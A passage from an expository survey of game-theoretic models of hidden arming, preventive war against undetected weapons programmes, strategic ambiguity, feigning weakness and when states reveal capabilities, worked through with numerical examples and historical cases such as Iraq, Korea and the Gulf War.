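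In the last two rows, arming and war move in opposite directions, so judging these policies by their effect on arming alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about war. Sending advisers who are useful only to a well-armed force gives A more reason to arm, but it also makes B much more cautious about offering too little. Help for an unarmed A discourages arming but makes B bargain harder. Because cheaper arms can also make war less likely in this model, Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American weapons for Taiwan may help to keep the peace. That conclusion depends on B being able to adjust its offer.

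In all four rows, hidden arming leaves the two states together 10 worse off on average, which is exactly the cost of arming. The loss can come from war or from spending on arms. Halving the damage reduces the average loss from war to 3.3 from 5, but spending on arms rises from 5 to 6.7. The aid mainly shifts value from B to A, raising A's average result from 60 to 65 and lowering B's from 30 to 25. Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that natural forms of intervention are "largely self-defeating".

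Their formula conflicts with their policy suggestion that aid targeted at the most destructive wars, those against an armed challenger, would make war less likely. If aid halves the damage only when A is armed, D falls to 10 and G rises to 25, so the risk of war increases to 29%.

The model also assumes that both sides know in advance what help will come. Unexpected aid could relieve suffering without affecting earlier decisions. Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that the prospect of reconstruction aid, like that sent to Rwanda, encouraged rebel groups to arm over the next 15 years, but they do not test this.

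### Hidden investment before a trade

A similar problem arises in trade, where a buyer may hesitate to invest in using a product if the seller can later raise the price and take the benefit. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose an item is worth 50 to a buyer, who can secretly spend 20 to make it worth 100. The item is worth nothing to the seller, who names a single price. If the seller expected no investment, it would charge 50, and the buyer would then gain by investing. If the seller expected investment, it would charge 100, and the buyer would lose 20 by investing. In equilibrium, the buyer invests half the time and the seller charges 100 60% of the time. The sale fails when the buyer has not invested and the price is 100, which happens 30% of the time. On average, neither is better off than if investment had been impossible.

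*The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) uses an example of this kind to explain a result by the economist Faruk Gul. The outcome closely resembles that of the one-sided model of arming and shows that hidden investment can also cause costly failure in trade.

But the failure depends on the seller having only one chance to name a price. In *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul, 2001), the seller can make a new offer soon after a refusal. As the time between offers shrinks, the buyer's investment becomes efficient, although the seller takes all the gains from trade. In the example, the buyer would almost always invest and get back just enough to cover the 20 it spent. Repeated offers may not help states in a crisis, because in the arming models a refusal means war, which leaves no chance to make another offer.

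Krähmer finds that even a single offer can be enough if investment becomes increasingly expensive. Suppose the buyer chooses a project's chance of success, p, at a cost of 20p + 50p². If the price is 50, the buyer does best with a 30% chance of success. The seller then prefers a certain sale at 50 to a 30% chance of selling at 100. The sale always goes through and the investment is efficient, even though the seller doesn't know the chosen odds or the result.

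Akçay and colleagues found that bargaining can also succeed when both the buyer and the seller invest in secret. They start from a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. If a buyer and a seller each hide how much they value an item, and their possible values overlap, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that every worthwhile trade takes place. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Under the best available rule, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does, so a buyer who values it at 20 can never get it, even if the seller values it at 0.

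Costly investment could never produce this spread of values, because no buyer would pay to reach a value of 20. It also could not produce any other spread that would make worthwhile trades fail under the best available rule, so the item always ends up with whoever values it more.

However, the wrong party may have invested. Suppose the seller can spend 50 to make the item worth 80 to itself, while the buyer can spend 20 to make it worth 70. The buyer's investment would be better, with a net gain of 50 instead of 30. But if the seller expects to keep the item and invests first, the buyer cannot offer enough to persuade the seller to part with it. The buyer could prevent this coordination failure by committing in advance to pay, say, 40.

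Efficiency is also harder to achieve if one side's investment affects how much the other side values the item being traded. In *Rigidity in bilateral trade with holdup* (2008), the seller makes a hidden investment of this kind. In general, no trading rule can then produce both efficient investment and efficient trade without an outside subsidy.

Arms also affect the rival, but they do so when bargaining fails. Meirowitz and Ramsay contrast arms with investment before a trade, which typically makes an agreement more valuable. The seller's investment in Akçay and colleagues' model is a partial exception, because it benefits the seller if the seller keeps the item. But keeping the item, unlike war, destroys nothing, and it is the right outcome if the seller values the item more than the buyer does.

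A successful investment makes a buyer more willing to accept a given price, because the buyer then has more to lose if there is no deal. A successful weapons project makes a state more willing to reject a given offer, because the state then has less to lose. In Krähmer's setting, a 30% chance of success led the seller to keep its price low, and every sale went through. If A's secret weapons project had the same 30% chance, B would offer only 50, because it needs at least an even chance that A is strong before it will offer 70, and there would be war whenever the project succeeded.

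## Models of preventive war against a programme that cannot be seen

Weapons programmes often take years, so a rival can attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival cannot tell whether a programme exists, it may also attack a state that has none. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) offer a model to explain such wars and illustrate it with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

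### A secret investment and a chance to strike first

The model has two periods, and A and B divide a prize in each. Only A can arm. The first period goes as follows:

1. A secretly decides whether to invest in new weapons, at a cost of k.
2. If A has invested, B finds evidence of it with probability d, the detection probability. If A has not invested, B never finds any.
3. B either attacks or offers A a share of the prize.

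The weapons arrive in the second period. If A invested and B did not attack, A is now stronger and B has to offer it more. An attack in the first period stops the programme, so A stays weak.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each period. War is worth 20 to A without the new weapons and 60 with them. A war in the first period is worth 60 to B, so it destroys 20 of the 100. Investing costs A 10, and B has a 50% chance of detecting it. Both states value a gain in the second period at 90% of the same gain in the first.

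B offers A only what A could get by fighting, which is 20 if A is weak and 60 if it is strong. Investing therefore brings A an extra 40 in the second period, worth 36 at the start, and B loses the same amount. Call this amount G, and let C be the damage done by a preventive war, which is 20 here. Any one of three conditions is enough to keep the peace:

- **G ≤ k.** The weapons are not worth their cost, so A does not invest.
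- **G ≤ C.** A preventive war would cost B more than the shift in power, so B puts up with a stronger A.
- **(1 − d)G ≤ k.** B is so likely to detect a programme that A would not invest even if B attacked only when it had evidence.

None of these holds in the example, since 36 is more than both 10 and 20, and half of 36 is more than 10. If A were certain to invest, B would always attack and the money would be wasted. If A were certain not to invest, B would never attack without evidence, so A would gain by investing. Both states therefore randomise, A over whether to invest and B over whether to attack without evidence.

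Consider B when it has found nothing. An attack costs it 20 for certain and saves it 36 if A has a hidden programme, so B is indifferent when it puts the chance of a hidden programme at 20/36, or 56%. A is indifferent when its programme has a 10/36 chance of surviving, or 28%. B fails to detect the programme half the time, so it must then hold back 56% of the time (the two figures of 56% match only by coincidence). Debs and Monteiro give the general solution. The probability that A invests is

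q = 1 / (d + (1 − d)G/C),

and the probability that B stays at peace when it has found nothing is

r = k / ((1 − d)G).

There is peace only if B finds no evidence and also holds back, so

probability of war = 1 − (1 − qd)r.

In the example, A invests 71% of the time and the risk of war is 64%. This risk is made up of a 36% chance that B detects a programme and attacks it, a 16% chance that B attacks a programme it has not detected, and a 13% chance that B attacks when there is no programme. (The parts add up to 64% before rounding.) About 20% of the wars are therefore mistaken.

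A gains nothing on average from being able to arm in secret. It gets 38 over the two periods, the same as if it could not arm, while B gets 132 instead of 152. B would give up as much as 20 for a reliable way to check that A was not arming, and in the model A would lose nothing by allowing the check.

### The sudden effect of better detection

The risk of war does not fall steadily to zero as detection improves:

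| Detection probability | Chance that A invests | Risk of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 72% | 44% |
| 25% | 63% | 69% | 34% |
| 50% | 71% | 64% | 20% |
| 70% | 81% | 60% | 2% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | – |

Investment and war both stop once the detection probability reaches about 72%, where (1 − d)G equals k. Just below that point, A invests 82% of the time and the risk of war is 59%.

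Up to the threshold, A invests more often as detection improves, because finding nothing reassures B more and A has to invest more often to keep B unsure. B also attacks less often without evidence, and almost all the remaining wars are attacks on programmes that B has detected. Past the threshold, these attacks alone make investing not worthwhile for A, so it stops.

A government that paid for better intelligence might therefore see little benefit for a long time. It might even see more secret programmes and conclude that the effort was failing. In the earlier model, where discovery came before bargaining, the risk of war fell steadily because B used what it learned to make a better offer, not to attack.

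The size of the drop depends partly on B knowing exactly what A's programme costs. Suppose B knows only that the cost is between 8 and 12, with every value equally likely. As detection improves, the states with the most expensive programmes give up first. Investment then falls steeply to zero as the probability of detection rises from about 69% to 78%, rather than in a single jump.

### Why full transparency brings peace

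If B is certain to detect any investment, there is no war, though A may still arm. A can arm without provoking an attack if B would lose more by fighting than by letting A arm. Otherwise, A knows that B would attack and does not arm.

Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. In the usual account of preventive war, a state's power grows because its economy does. The state cannot simply choose to stop growing, so a rival cannot deter that growth by threatening to attack.

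The result also depends on the order of moves, which lets B see the investment in time to stop it. In Jackson and Morelli's model, both countries chose their forces at the same time, and visible arms did not guarantee peace. A programme that produced weapons before B could organise an attack would be dangerous even if B saw it at once.

### Why effective strikes lead to more mistakes

Mistaken wars are more common when a strike is effective and brings the attacker few losses, because the prospect of such a strike discourages the rival from arming.

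Suppose a preventive war destroys 10 instead of 20. B is now willing to attack on weaker suspicion, so A can invest only 43% of the time. When B has found nothing, it still attacks 44% of the time, because that probability depends on A's payoffs, not on B's. The probability of war falls slightly, from 64% to 57%, but the share of wars that are mistaken, because A has no programme, rises from 20% to 44%.

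Debs and Monteiro study the effectiveness of preventive war in a version of the model with no final period. Once A has the new weapons, it keeps them forever. A preventive war stops A from arming for N periods, after which it can try again.

The longer horizon makes deterrence much harder. A permanent gain of 40 per period is worth 360 at the start, so with the cost still at 10, B would need a detection probability of about 97% to deter A. Suppose instead that the programme costs 100 and B detects programmes half the time. The higher cost brings the threshold back to 72%.

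If a war sets A back by one period, A invests in 8% of the periods when it can. The risk of war in such a period is 47%, and 88% of the wars are mistaken. If a war sets A back by ten periods, A invests only 2% of the time, but the risk of war is still 45%, and the mistaken share rises to 97%. B is then willing to attack if it sees even a 1% chance of a hidden programme, because the possible loss is so large and the attack protects it for so long. These wars are less frequent, since B has no reason to attack again during the ten periods after an attack.

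The figures are extreme because, in the model, the advantage is permanent and B recovers fully from each war. They are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### What repeated play can and cannot repair

In a long relationship, the two states might agree that A will not arm and that B will give A more than 20 in return. If either breaks the agreement, they go back to the pattern of secret investment and attack. The threat of going back often makes cooperation possible when players care enough about the future.

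The payments create a problem here because B could stop making them and use the threat of war to keep A weak. This is more tempting when war is effective. In the example with a programme that costs 100, A needs at least 8.4 extra per period to refrain from arming. B is willing to pay up to 9.5 if a war sets A back by one period, so an agreement is possible, but at most 6.6 if a war sets A back by two periods, so the agreement fails.

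Debs and Monteiro show that agreements can fail even when both states value the future almost as much as the present. Better detection helps here too, because it reduces the payment A needs. With a detection probability of 60%, A would need only 4.6.

### If the evidence can be false

In all these versions B can miss a programme, but it never wrongly concludes that one exists. Real intelligence services make both errors. They may believe a defector who lies, or mistake a civilian factory for a military one.

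Peace above the 72% threshold is no longer certain if alarms can be false. If A never armed, B would know that any alarm was false and ignore it, so A could safely arm. A must therefore arm some of the time, and B must sometimes attack after an alarm without being sure it is genuine.

Suppose that, in the two-period example, B detects a programme 90% of the time and receives a false alarm 5% of the time when A has not invested. Without false alarms there would be no war. With a 5% false alarm rate, A invests 6% of the time, B attacks after 80% of alarms, and the risk of war is 8%. If the false alarm rate rises to 20%, A invests 22% of the time and the risk of war is 28%.

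In both cases 44% of the wars are mistaken, because B is indifferent about attacking only if 56% of alarms are genuine, however common false alarms are. Good detection keeps most of its benefit if false alarms are rare, but an agency that finds more real programmes by raising many more false alarms could make war more likely.

### When the rival knows of the programme but not its progress

A state often has little doubt that its rival's programme exists. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, point out that the United States knew of the Soviet nuclear programme, and Egypt of Israel's, long before either programme succeeded. But neither the United States nor Egypt knew how close its rival was to producing a weapon.

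In their model, B already has a new weapon and A is trying to get it. A does not choose whether to try, and its success depends on chance. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 per period, but now forever. B would win a war 80% of the time today and 50% of the time once A had the weapon. War would reduce each state's payoff by 5 in every period from then on.

Fighting today is worth 75 per period to B. The most A could offer to avoid an attack is the whole prize until the weapon arrived, which would give B 25 more than fighting in each period that it waited. But once A had the weapon, B would get only 55 per period, which is 20 less than if it had fought today. That loss would begin in the next period and be permanent, so it is equivalent to losing 180 now. B therefore attacks if A's chance of getting the weapon in the current period is more than 25/180, or about 14%.

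A large shift in power is thus not enough to cause war. B can also wait if it expects the shift to take a long time. B would not attack to prevent a shift smaller than the two states' combined costs of war, even if A were certain to succeed in the next period.

A's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. Suppose it is 2% in the first period and rises by two percentage points each period after that. B waits for six periods and attacks in the seventh, when the chance reaches 14%. By then there is a 36% chance that A already has the weapon. A government that let a rival acquire a dangerous weapon may therefore have been willing to fight but waited too long. Bas and Coe suggest this is partly how the United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949.

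This gives A a reason for secrecy that is missing from Debs and Monteiro's model, in which B attacks as soon as it has evidence of a programme. If B could follow A's progress exactly, it could wait until A was about to succeed and then attack. If B sees nothing, it doesn't know when A will succeed, and the chance that A will do so in any one period may never seem high enough to justify a war. A's statements do not help B, since A would always say that progress was slow. Inspections could help, and A might want them if its programme really was going slowly.

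War can also start before either state has the weapon. If B thinks that A will probably get it first, and that war will follow anyway once either state succeeds, B has less to gain from waiting. Earlier models of preventive war left this out by assuming that every shift in power would favour the same state.

### Waiting for news

The 2012 model leaves out A's decision to start a programme. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), also by Bas and Coe, includes it. A must complete two steps to get a nuclear weapon, such as producing the fuel and then building the bomb. Each step takes an unpredictable amount of time. In every period B either learns which step A has reached or learns nothing, but B finds out at once if A gets the weapon.

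Unless the two states have an agreement, A always pursues the weapon. In the model, the programme costs A nothing (k is zero, in Debs and Monteiro's terms), and B does not reward A for holding back. Imperfect detection therefore does not deter A.

If news that A had completed the first step would be enough to make B fight, B attacks as soon as it gets that news. It may also attack after enough periods without news. B's estimate of A's progress during those periods depends on how hard the second step is. In the table below, A has a 30% chance per period of completing the first step.

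| Periods without news | Chance that A has completed the first step, if the second succeeds 20% of the time | The same, if the second succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 54% | 32% |
| 5 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 87% | 42% |

If the second step is hard, B eventually becomes almost sure that A has reached it and is stuck there. B never puts the chance of this above 43% when the step is easy, because a state that had reached it would probably have a weapon already. B may then wait indefinitely without becoming sure enough to attack.

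*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) includes an earlier version of this model, written with Bas, and describes several ways the same conflict can unfold. A may succeed before B is seriously worried. B may discover that A is close and attack at once, or it may grow more suspicious until it attacks without learning anything new. The suspicion may also build into a crisis that ends when B learns that A is still at the first step, after which the process starts again. Of two identical pairs of states, one could therefore end up at war and the other at peace by luck alone, which makes it hard to learn what causes preventive wars from a few historical cases.

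Bas and Coe call a war mistaken if B attacks while A is still at the first step. This is a milder error than the one in Debs and Monteiro's model, because A does have a programme and B is wrong only about how far it has got. Bas and Coe's model leaves out false reports of A's progress. Coe argues that such reports would make these mistaken wars more likely, because B would more often attack without being sure.

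### Better monitoring and slower programmes

In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection always lowers the risk of war or leaves it at zero. In Bas and Coe's model, it can raise the risk, because without an agreement every programme ends in either a weapon or a war, so anything that makes a weapon less likely makes war more likely.

Suppose again that A completes the first step 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and that the chance of news in each period rises from 10% to 50%. If B attacks only when it learns that A has completed the first step, A's chance of getting the weapon falls from 71% to 33%, and the risk of war rises from 29% to 67%. But if B attacks after a single period without news, A's chance of getting the weapon rises from 6% to 9%, because news that A is still at the first step reassures B and gives A more time.

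These figures hold B's patience fixed, but in the simulations by Bas and Coe, better monitoring generally makes B willing to wait longer, and premature wars become rarer. It is therefore much easier to predict that monitoring will reduce mistakes than that it will reduce war.

Efforts to slow a programme, such as limits on equipment exports, can also backfire. A small delay that does not change when B would attack makes A less likely to get the weapon. A larger delay usually makes B willing to wait longer, and the extra time can more than make up for the slower work. Similarly, foreign help that greatly speeds up a programme may make A less likely to succeed, because B attacks sooner.

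An agreement could avoid both the weapon and the war. Coe works out when such an agreement is possible once B knows that A has completed the first step. B must be willing to fight if A cheats, and A must have more to lose than to gain by cheating. With the payoffs from the 2012 example, war destroys 10 per period, so 10 is the most that B can offer A for complying and later take away. The weapon would shift 30 per period towards A.

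Even with perfect detection, an agreement is possible only when each attempt has between about a 14% and a 33% chance of success. Below that range, B would rather let A continue than fight, so its threat to fight is not credible. At 20%, cheating gains A 6 on average, and B can deter it by detecting at least half of the attempts that fail, since it sees the successful ones anyway. At 50%, cheating gains A 15, and even perfect detection does not deter it.

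The prospect of such an agreement can encourage a programme. If B would offer A concessions to stop at the second step, A has a reason to complete the first even if it does not much want the weapon. B could discourage this by threatening to attack rather than negotiate, but once A has completed the first step, both states would prefer the agreement. Coe suggests that a state might still carry out the threat if it faced several potential nuclear powers and wanted to deter the others.

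## Models of why states stay ambiguous, feign weakness or bluff

A state that has armed in secret can still try to prove its strength before fighting starts. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander had refused several demands to surrender and suspected another bluff, so a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. The Union commander then surrendered, and both sides avoided a battle.

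Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* describes several such cases. They pose a problem for any theory that blames war on hidden arms, because if strength is easy to prove, strong states should prove it and their rivals should take silence as a sign of weakness. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori found a peaceful equilibrium once they let states reveal their forces perfectly. Hidden arms therefore lead to war only if armed states cannot prove their strength or have a reason not to. In the one-sided model with offers of 50 and 70, an armed A gained nothing by proving its strength, and in other models it can lose by doing so.

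### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Under a policy of ambiguity, a state neither proves nor disproves that it has a capability. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a small power, A, and a big power, B. A secretly decides whether to invest in advanced weapons and learns whether the investment has worked. A then accepts or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, B decides whether to attack.

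Suppose investing works half the time. If attacked, A loses 50 if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed. A does not know how aggressive B is. There is a 10% chance that B is a dove, which would not attack even an unarmed A, and a 10% chance that it is a hawk, which would attack even an armed A. Otherwise B is an opportunist, which would gain between 0 and 10 by attacking an unarmed A, with all values equally likely. A's weapons would reduce B's payoff by 50 in a war and by 10 if B left A alone, so they lower B's gain from attacking by 40.

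If inspectors reveal whether A is armed, B attacks an unarmed A 90% of the time and an armed one 10% of the time. Investing then cuts A's average loss from attack from 45 to 23, so A always invests if investing costs 8.

If A refuses inspections, B has to guess whether A is armed. Weapons save A 40 in an attack and investing works half the time, so investing is worth 20 to A if B attacks. Investing costs 8, so A is indifferent between investing and not investing when the risk of attack is 8/20, or 40%, as in Meirowitz and Ramsay's formula. The risk is 40% if only opportunists with more than 6.25 to gain attack. This happens when B believes there is about a 16% chance that A is armed. Since investing works half the time, A must invest 31% of the time.

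An unarmed A now faces attack 40% of the time instead of 90%, and saves the cost of the weapons. The table shows the results at other costs. With inspections, A would always invest at these costs, and the risk of attack would be 50%.

| Cost of investing | Chance that A invests, without inspections | Risk of attack, without inspections | A's average loss, without inspections | A's average loss, with inspections |
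|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 12.5 | 28 |
| 8 | 31% | 40% | 20 | 31 |
| 12 | 19% | 60% | 30 | 35 |
| 16 | 6% | 80% | 40 | 39 |

Inspections increase arming in every row, but they reduce the risk of attack when investing costs more than 10. When A rarely arms, it deters few opportunists, so a policy that limits the spread of weapons can make war more likely. In the last row, every kind of B prefers ambiguity, while A would lose slightly less with inspections.

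Baliga and Sjöström found that the case for inspections depends on how much weapons cost. In the example, A always invests in weapons if they cost less than 2, with or without inspections, so inspections at least save B from mistakes. Between 2 and about 7, A invests less often without inspections, but some opportunistic types of B would still rather know whether A is armed. Between about 7 and 17.5, every type of B is better off not knowing. Above 17.5, inspections can keep A from arming, as supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expect.

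An armed A also needs a reason to refuse inspectors, or refusal would reveal that A was unarmed. That reason is B's fear that A's leader is reckless and might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. The chance of this is small, and the figures above ignore it. A reckless leader gains more than others from keeping the weapons in peacetime, and so has more reason to show them if that might prevent an attack. If A volunteered to reveal its weapons, B would therefore suspect that A's leader was reckless. Without this fear, armed states would always reveal their weapons and the ambiguity would end. Even with it, the model has another equilibrium in which A always discloses, so it cannot predict which equilibrium a pair of states will follow.

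In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, A could safely let B check for a secret programme, because B attacks only to stop one. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunists attack because A has no weapons, and B cannot promise to leave an unarmed A alone. B in effect makes that promise by forgoing inspections. Inspections can therefore protect or expose a weak state, depending on why its rival might attack.

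B can also tell A whether it wants inspections. Opportunists may demand them, because the result would affect their decision. Doves and hawks have already decided, so both prefer a conciliatory message that discourages A from arming. Such a message can reassure A only if hawks are rare enough. If investing costs 5, A always arms when it thinks the chance of an attack is above 25%. A conciliatory message would imply at least a 50% risk if hawks and doves were equally common, but it could reassure A if there were nine doves for every hawk.

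Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, which may deter attack without provoking sanctions or a regional arms race. Saddam Hussein apparently hoped that doubt about Iraq's banned weapons would protect the country after it no longer had them.

### Looking weak in order to win

A state that may soon have to fight has another reason to hide its strength. A strong state can win concessions in bargaining by looking strong, but if bargaining fails, it would rather have looked weak, because its enemy will be less prepared. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) showed how a strong state might deal with this trade-off.

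Suppose state A demands a share of a prize worth 100 from state B. B can accept or fight. If it fights, it can first mobilise more forces at a cost of 10. War itself costs each side 5. A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only A knows which.

| | A's chance of winning if B has not mobilised | A's chance of winning if B has mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| Weak A | 30% | 25% |
| Strong A | 90% | 70% |

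Mobilising is worth 5 to B against a weak A and 20 against a strong one. B therefore mobilises only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above one third.

In one equilibrium, a weak A always demands 55. A strong A demands 85 half the time and copies the weak A by demanding 55 the other half. B refuses three quarters of demands for 85 and mobilises each time it refuses. It refuses half of demands for 55 but does not mobilise, because only a third of the states demanding 55 are strong.

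A strong A averages 70 from either demand. If it asks for 85, it gets either 85 or a war against a mobilised B, which is worth 65. If it asks for 55, it gets either 55 or a war against an unprepared B, which is worth 85. It would rather fight even a mobilised B than settle for 55, so it makes the smaller demand only because it hopes B will refuse. War breaks out 56% of the time, and in one crisis out of eight, B goes unprepared into a war against a strong A.

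Feigning weakness works only if mobilising is worthwhile against a strong enemy but not against a weak one. B must also start out suspicious enough to mobilise. But if B mobilises on too little suspicion, the smaller demand has to be so low that a weak A would do better to demand 35, which B always accepts.

To lure B into war, a strong A must also prefer fighting a mobilised B to getting the smaller demand, which is more likely when the losses from fighting are small. Otherwise B can always accept the smaller demand, and a strong A that feigns weakness gives up part of the prize to avoid the risk of asking for more.

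Strong states feign weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. If a strong A would beat an unprepared B 95% of the time instead of 90%, B mobilises once it thinks A is more than 25% likely to be strong, and a strong A feigns weakness only a third of the time. Strong states feign weakness more often when mobilising is more costly for B. If the cost rises from 10 to 11, B doesn't mobilise until it thinks A is more than 40% likely to be strong, and a strong A feigns weakness two thirds of the time.

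Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. In late November, American commanders thought their side's 440,000 troops faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had entered North Korea over mountain roads, hiding by day. If they had to march in daylight, their officers could shoot any man who kept moving when aircraft appeared. The American commander, Douglas MacArthur, launched an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

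A visible deployment might have persuaded the Americans to stop further south, which is why the strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain. Slantchev answers that a visible deployment would also have exposed the troops to American air power and given the Americans time to prepare. China's demands were also modest. At one point it said South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas, as long as American troops did not. But Slantchev accepts that war may already have been unavoidable by November. If so, China gave up no real chance of deterrence by hiding its army, and the case is weaker evidence for the model.

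Slantchev also built a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight. B fights harder when it thinks A is more likely to be strong, so A still has reason to look weak. But Slantchev could not reproduce the case in which a strong A lures B into war, and suspected that the formula for the chance of victory was the reason. The incentive to hide strength is therefore better established than the surprise attack.

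A successful feint also makes it harder to correct either side's mistakes. B is confident because A has misled it, so A cannot treat that confidence as evidence that B is strong. Slantchev suggests democracies may be at a disadvantage because their open politics reveal whether they are willing to fight. A weak democracy would get worse terms, and a strong one would have to run a greater risk to get good terms.

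The result depends on A being unable to prove its strength, as Lindsey pointed out. If a strong A could prove its strength when making its demand, it could ask for 85 and B would accept, which is more than the 70 A averages by keeping B uncertain.

### Hiding how a state will fight

Lindsey's model lets state A prove its strength to state B perfectly and at no cost, but war can still occur. Both sides know how well A's most obvious attack would work, but only A knows how well an alternative would work. B has to choose which attack to guard against, and A benefits if B chooses wrongly.

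Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 6. There is a 40% chance that A's alternative is worse than the obvious attack (A is weak), a 50% chance that it is equally good (A is middling), and a 10% chance that it is better (A is strong). If A reveals its type, the two states split the savings from avoiding war. B guards against the obvious attack 70% of the time.

| Type of A | Chance of winning if B guards against the obvious attack | Chance of winning if B guards against the alternative | Share if A reveals its type | Average result if A fights |
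|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (uses the obvious attack) | 20% | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Middling (uses the alternative) | 40% | 20% | 30 | 28 |
| Strong (uses the alternative) | 80% | 40% | 40 | 62 |

When A is strong, it fights, because revealing its plan would show B what to defend. When A is middling, it reveals its type and settles. When A is weak, it is indifferent between fighting and settling, and fights half the time. It is willing to fight because it can expect little from bargaining, and because B may waste forces guarding against an attack that a weak A would never choose. War occurs 30% of the time, and A is weak in two thirds of these wars.

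B could keep the peace by offering 34, which is the most a weak A could get by fighting. But most types of A will reveal themselves and settle for less, so B risks war with a lower offer. In most models, a state that overestimates its rival concedes too much and avoids war. In Lindsey's model, it may also defend the wrong place, which can make an attack worthwhile. War is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise is worth little, A prefers to settle, and if it is worth a lot, B makes the safe offer.

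Lindsey uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of an underestimated opponent. American and Iraqi planners both expected a direct assault on Iraqi-occupied Kuwait to cause about 10,000 American casualties, which Washington considered unacceptable. American commanders instead planned to use satellite navigation to go around the Iraqi army through the western desert. More than 80% of their navigation receivers were commercial models, so Iraq could have bought some and checked any American claims about them. The United States stayed silent to protect the surprise. The case shows that a state may hide a capability it could easily prove, but nobody can tell whether Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had known.

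In 1756 Britain wrongly believed that France could invade across the English Channel, and France encouraged the belief by pretending to prepare an invasion. Britain kept too much of its fleet at home, and France seized Minorca, a British-held island in the Mediterranean.

Lindsey's argument applies best to secrets that would change how an enemy defends itself. A state that has secretly bought more of what it already had can reveal the purchase at the right moment and ask for a better deal.

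### Which capabilities states reveal

A weak state bluffs when it tries to pass for a strong one, usually to get a better bargain. Bluffing fails if the rival can demand proof, so it suits capabilities that are easy to display but hard to test. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked invincible, while American ships had better technology but looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull.

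Feigning weakness makes sense when a rival could counter a capability it knew about. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied the extreme case of capabilities that exploit a weakness in the rival's systems. A hacking tool that relies on a software flaw, for example, may become useless once the rival fixes the flaw. Long said on a podcast from the journal International Security (2021) that states are most willing to reveal such a capability when they have others like it and the rival would need a long time to respond, and least willing when they have no substitute and the rival could respond quickly.

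The value of revealing a hidden capability also depends on timing. In a major war, a state uses the capability. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness that the capability exploits and return to the dispute two years later (a commitment problem). Long therefore thought revealing a capability was most useful in peacetime, when it could influence what the rival built.

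Green and Long's main example is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret, because it gave unique warning of a Soviet attack and the Soviet Union could probably have countered it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviet Union, which then built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay in safer waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them, and naval leaders spoke about it openly because they thought the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines. They hoped to convince Soviet leaders that the competition was too expensive to win.

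A state may also reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy could show that its missiles reach distant ships but keep the technical details secret. A state that can demonstrate a weapon this way has less reason to choose between deterrence and surprise. Extreme secrecy can also make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it in realistic conditions may use it badly. American policy has combined disclosure and secrecy. In an article for War on the Rocks, Green and Long quoted a deputy defence secretary, Robert Work: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

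The choice is harder with more than one audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) models a state with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Proof of either condition would provoke one of them. Suppose the first attacks if it thinks the chance of a serious weapons programme is below 30%, and the second if it thinks the chance is above 60%. If both put it at 45%, neither attacks. If the first instead attacked below 60% and the second above 30%, any estimate they shared would lead at least one to attack. Hummel found that ambiguity depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is, though a real adversary can also decide how much to spy.

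### Secrecy from superiors at home

Officials sometimes keep military work secret from their own superiors, for reasons that have little to do with what a rival might learn. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky 2024) models a government researcher who can test a risky idea without telling a manager. Both want the same thing, but whoever approves a controversial step takes most of the political damage.

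Suppose a researcher's pilot study has a 20% chance of showing promise, in which case deploying the result is worth 60 each to the researcher and the manager. Whoever approves the pilot loses 10 politically, and whoever approves deployment loses 20. The other person loses a quarter as much. The manager would refuse an open request for the pilot, because a 20% chance of gaining 60 − 20 = 40 is worth 8, less than the 10 lost by approving it. The researcher would run it secretly, because a 20% chance of gaining 60 − 5 = 55 is worth 11, more than the 10 lost.

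The manager gains 5.5 on average if the researcher goes ahead in secret, so the manager prefers not to ask questions even if asking is free. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two US Central Intelligence Agency projects, the CORONA reconnaissance satellite and the MKULTRA mind-control experiments. Foreign threats matter indirectly, because they are why such agencies are allowed to keep secrets.

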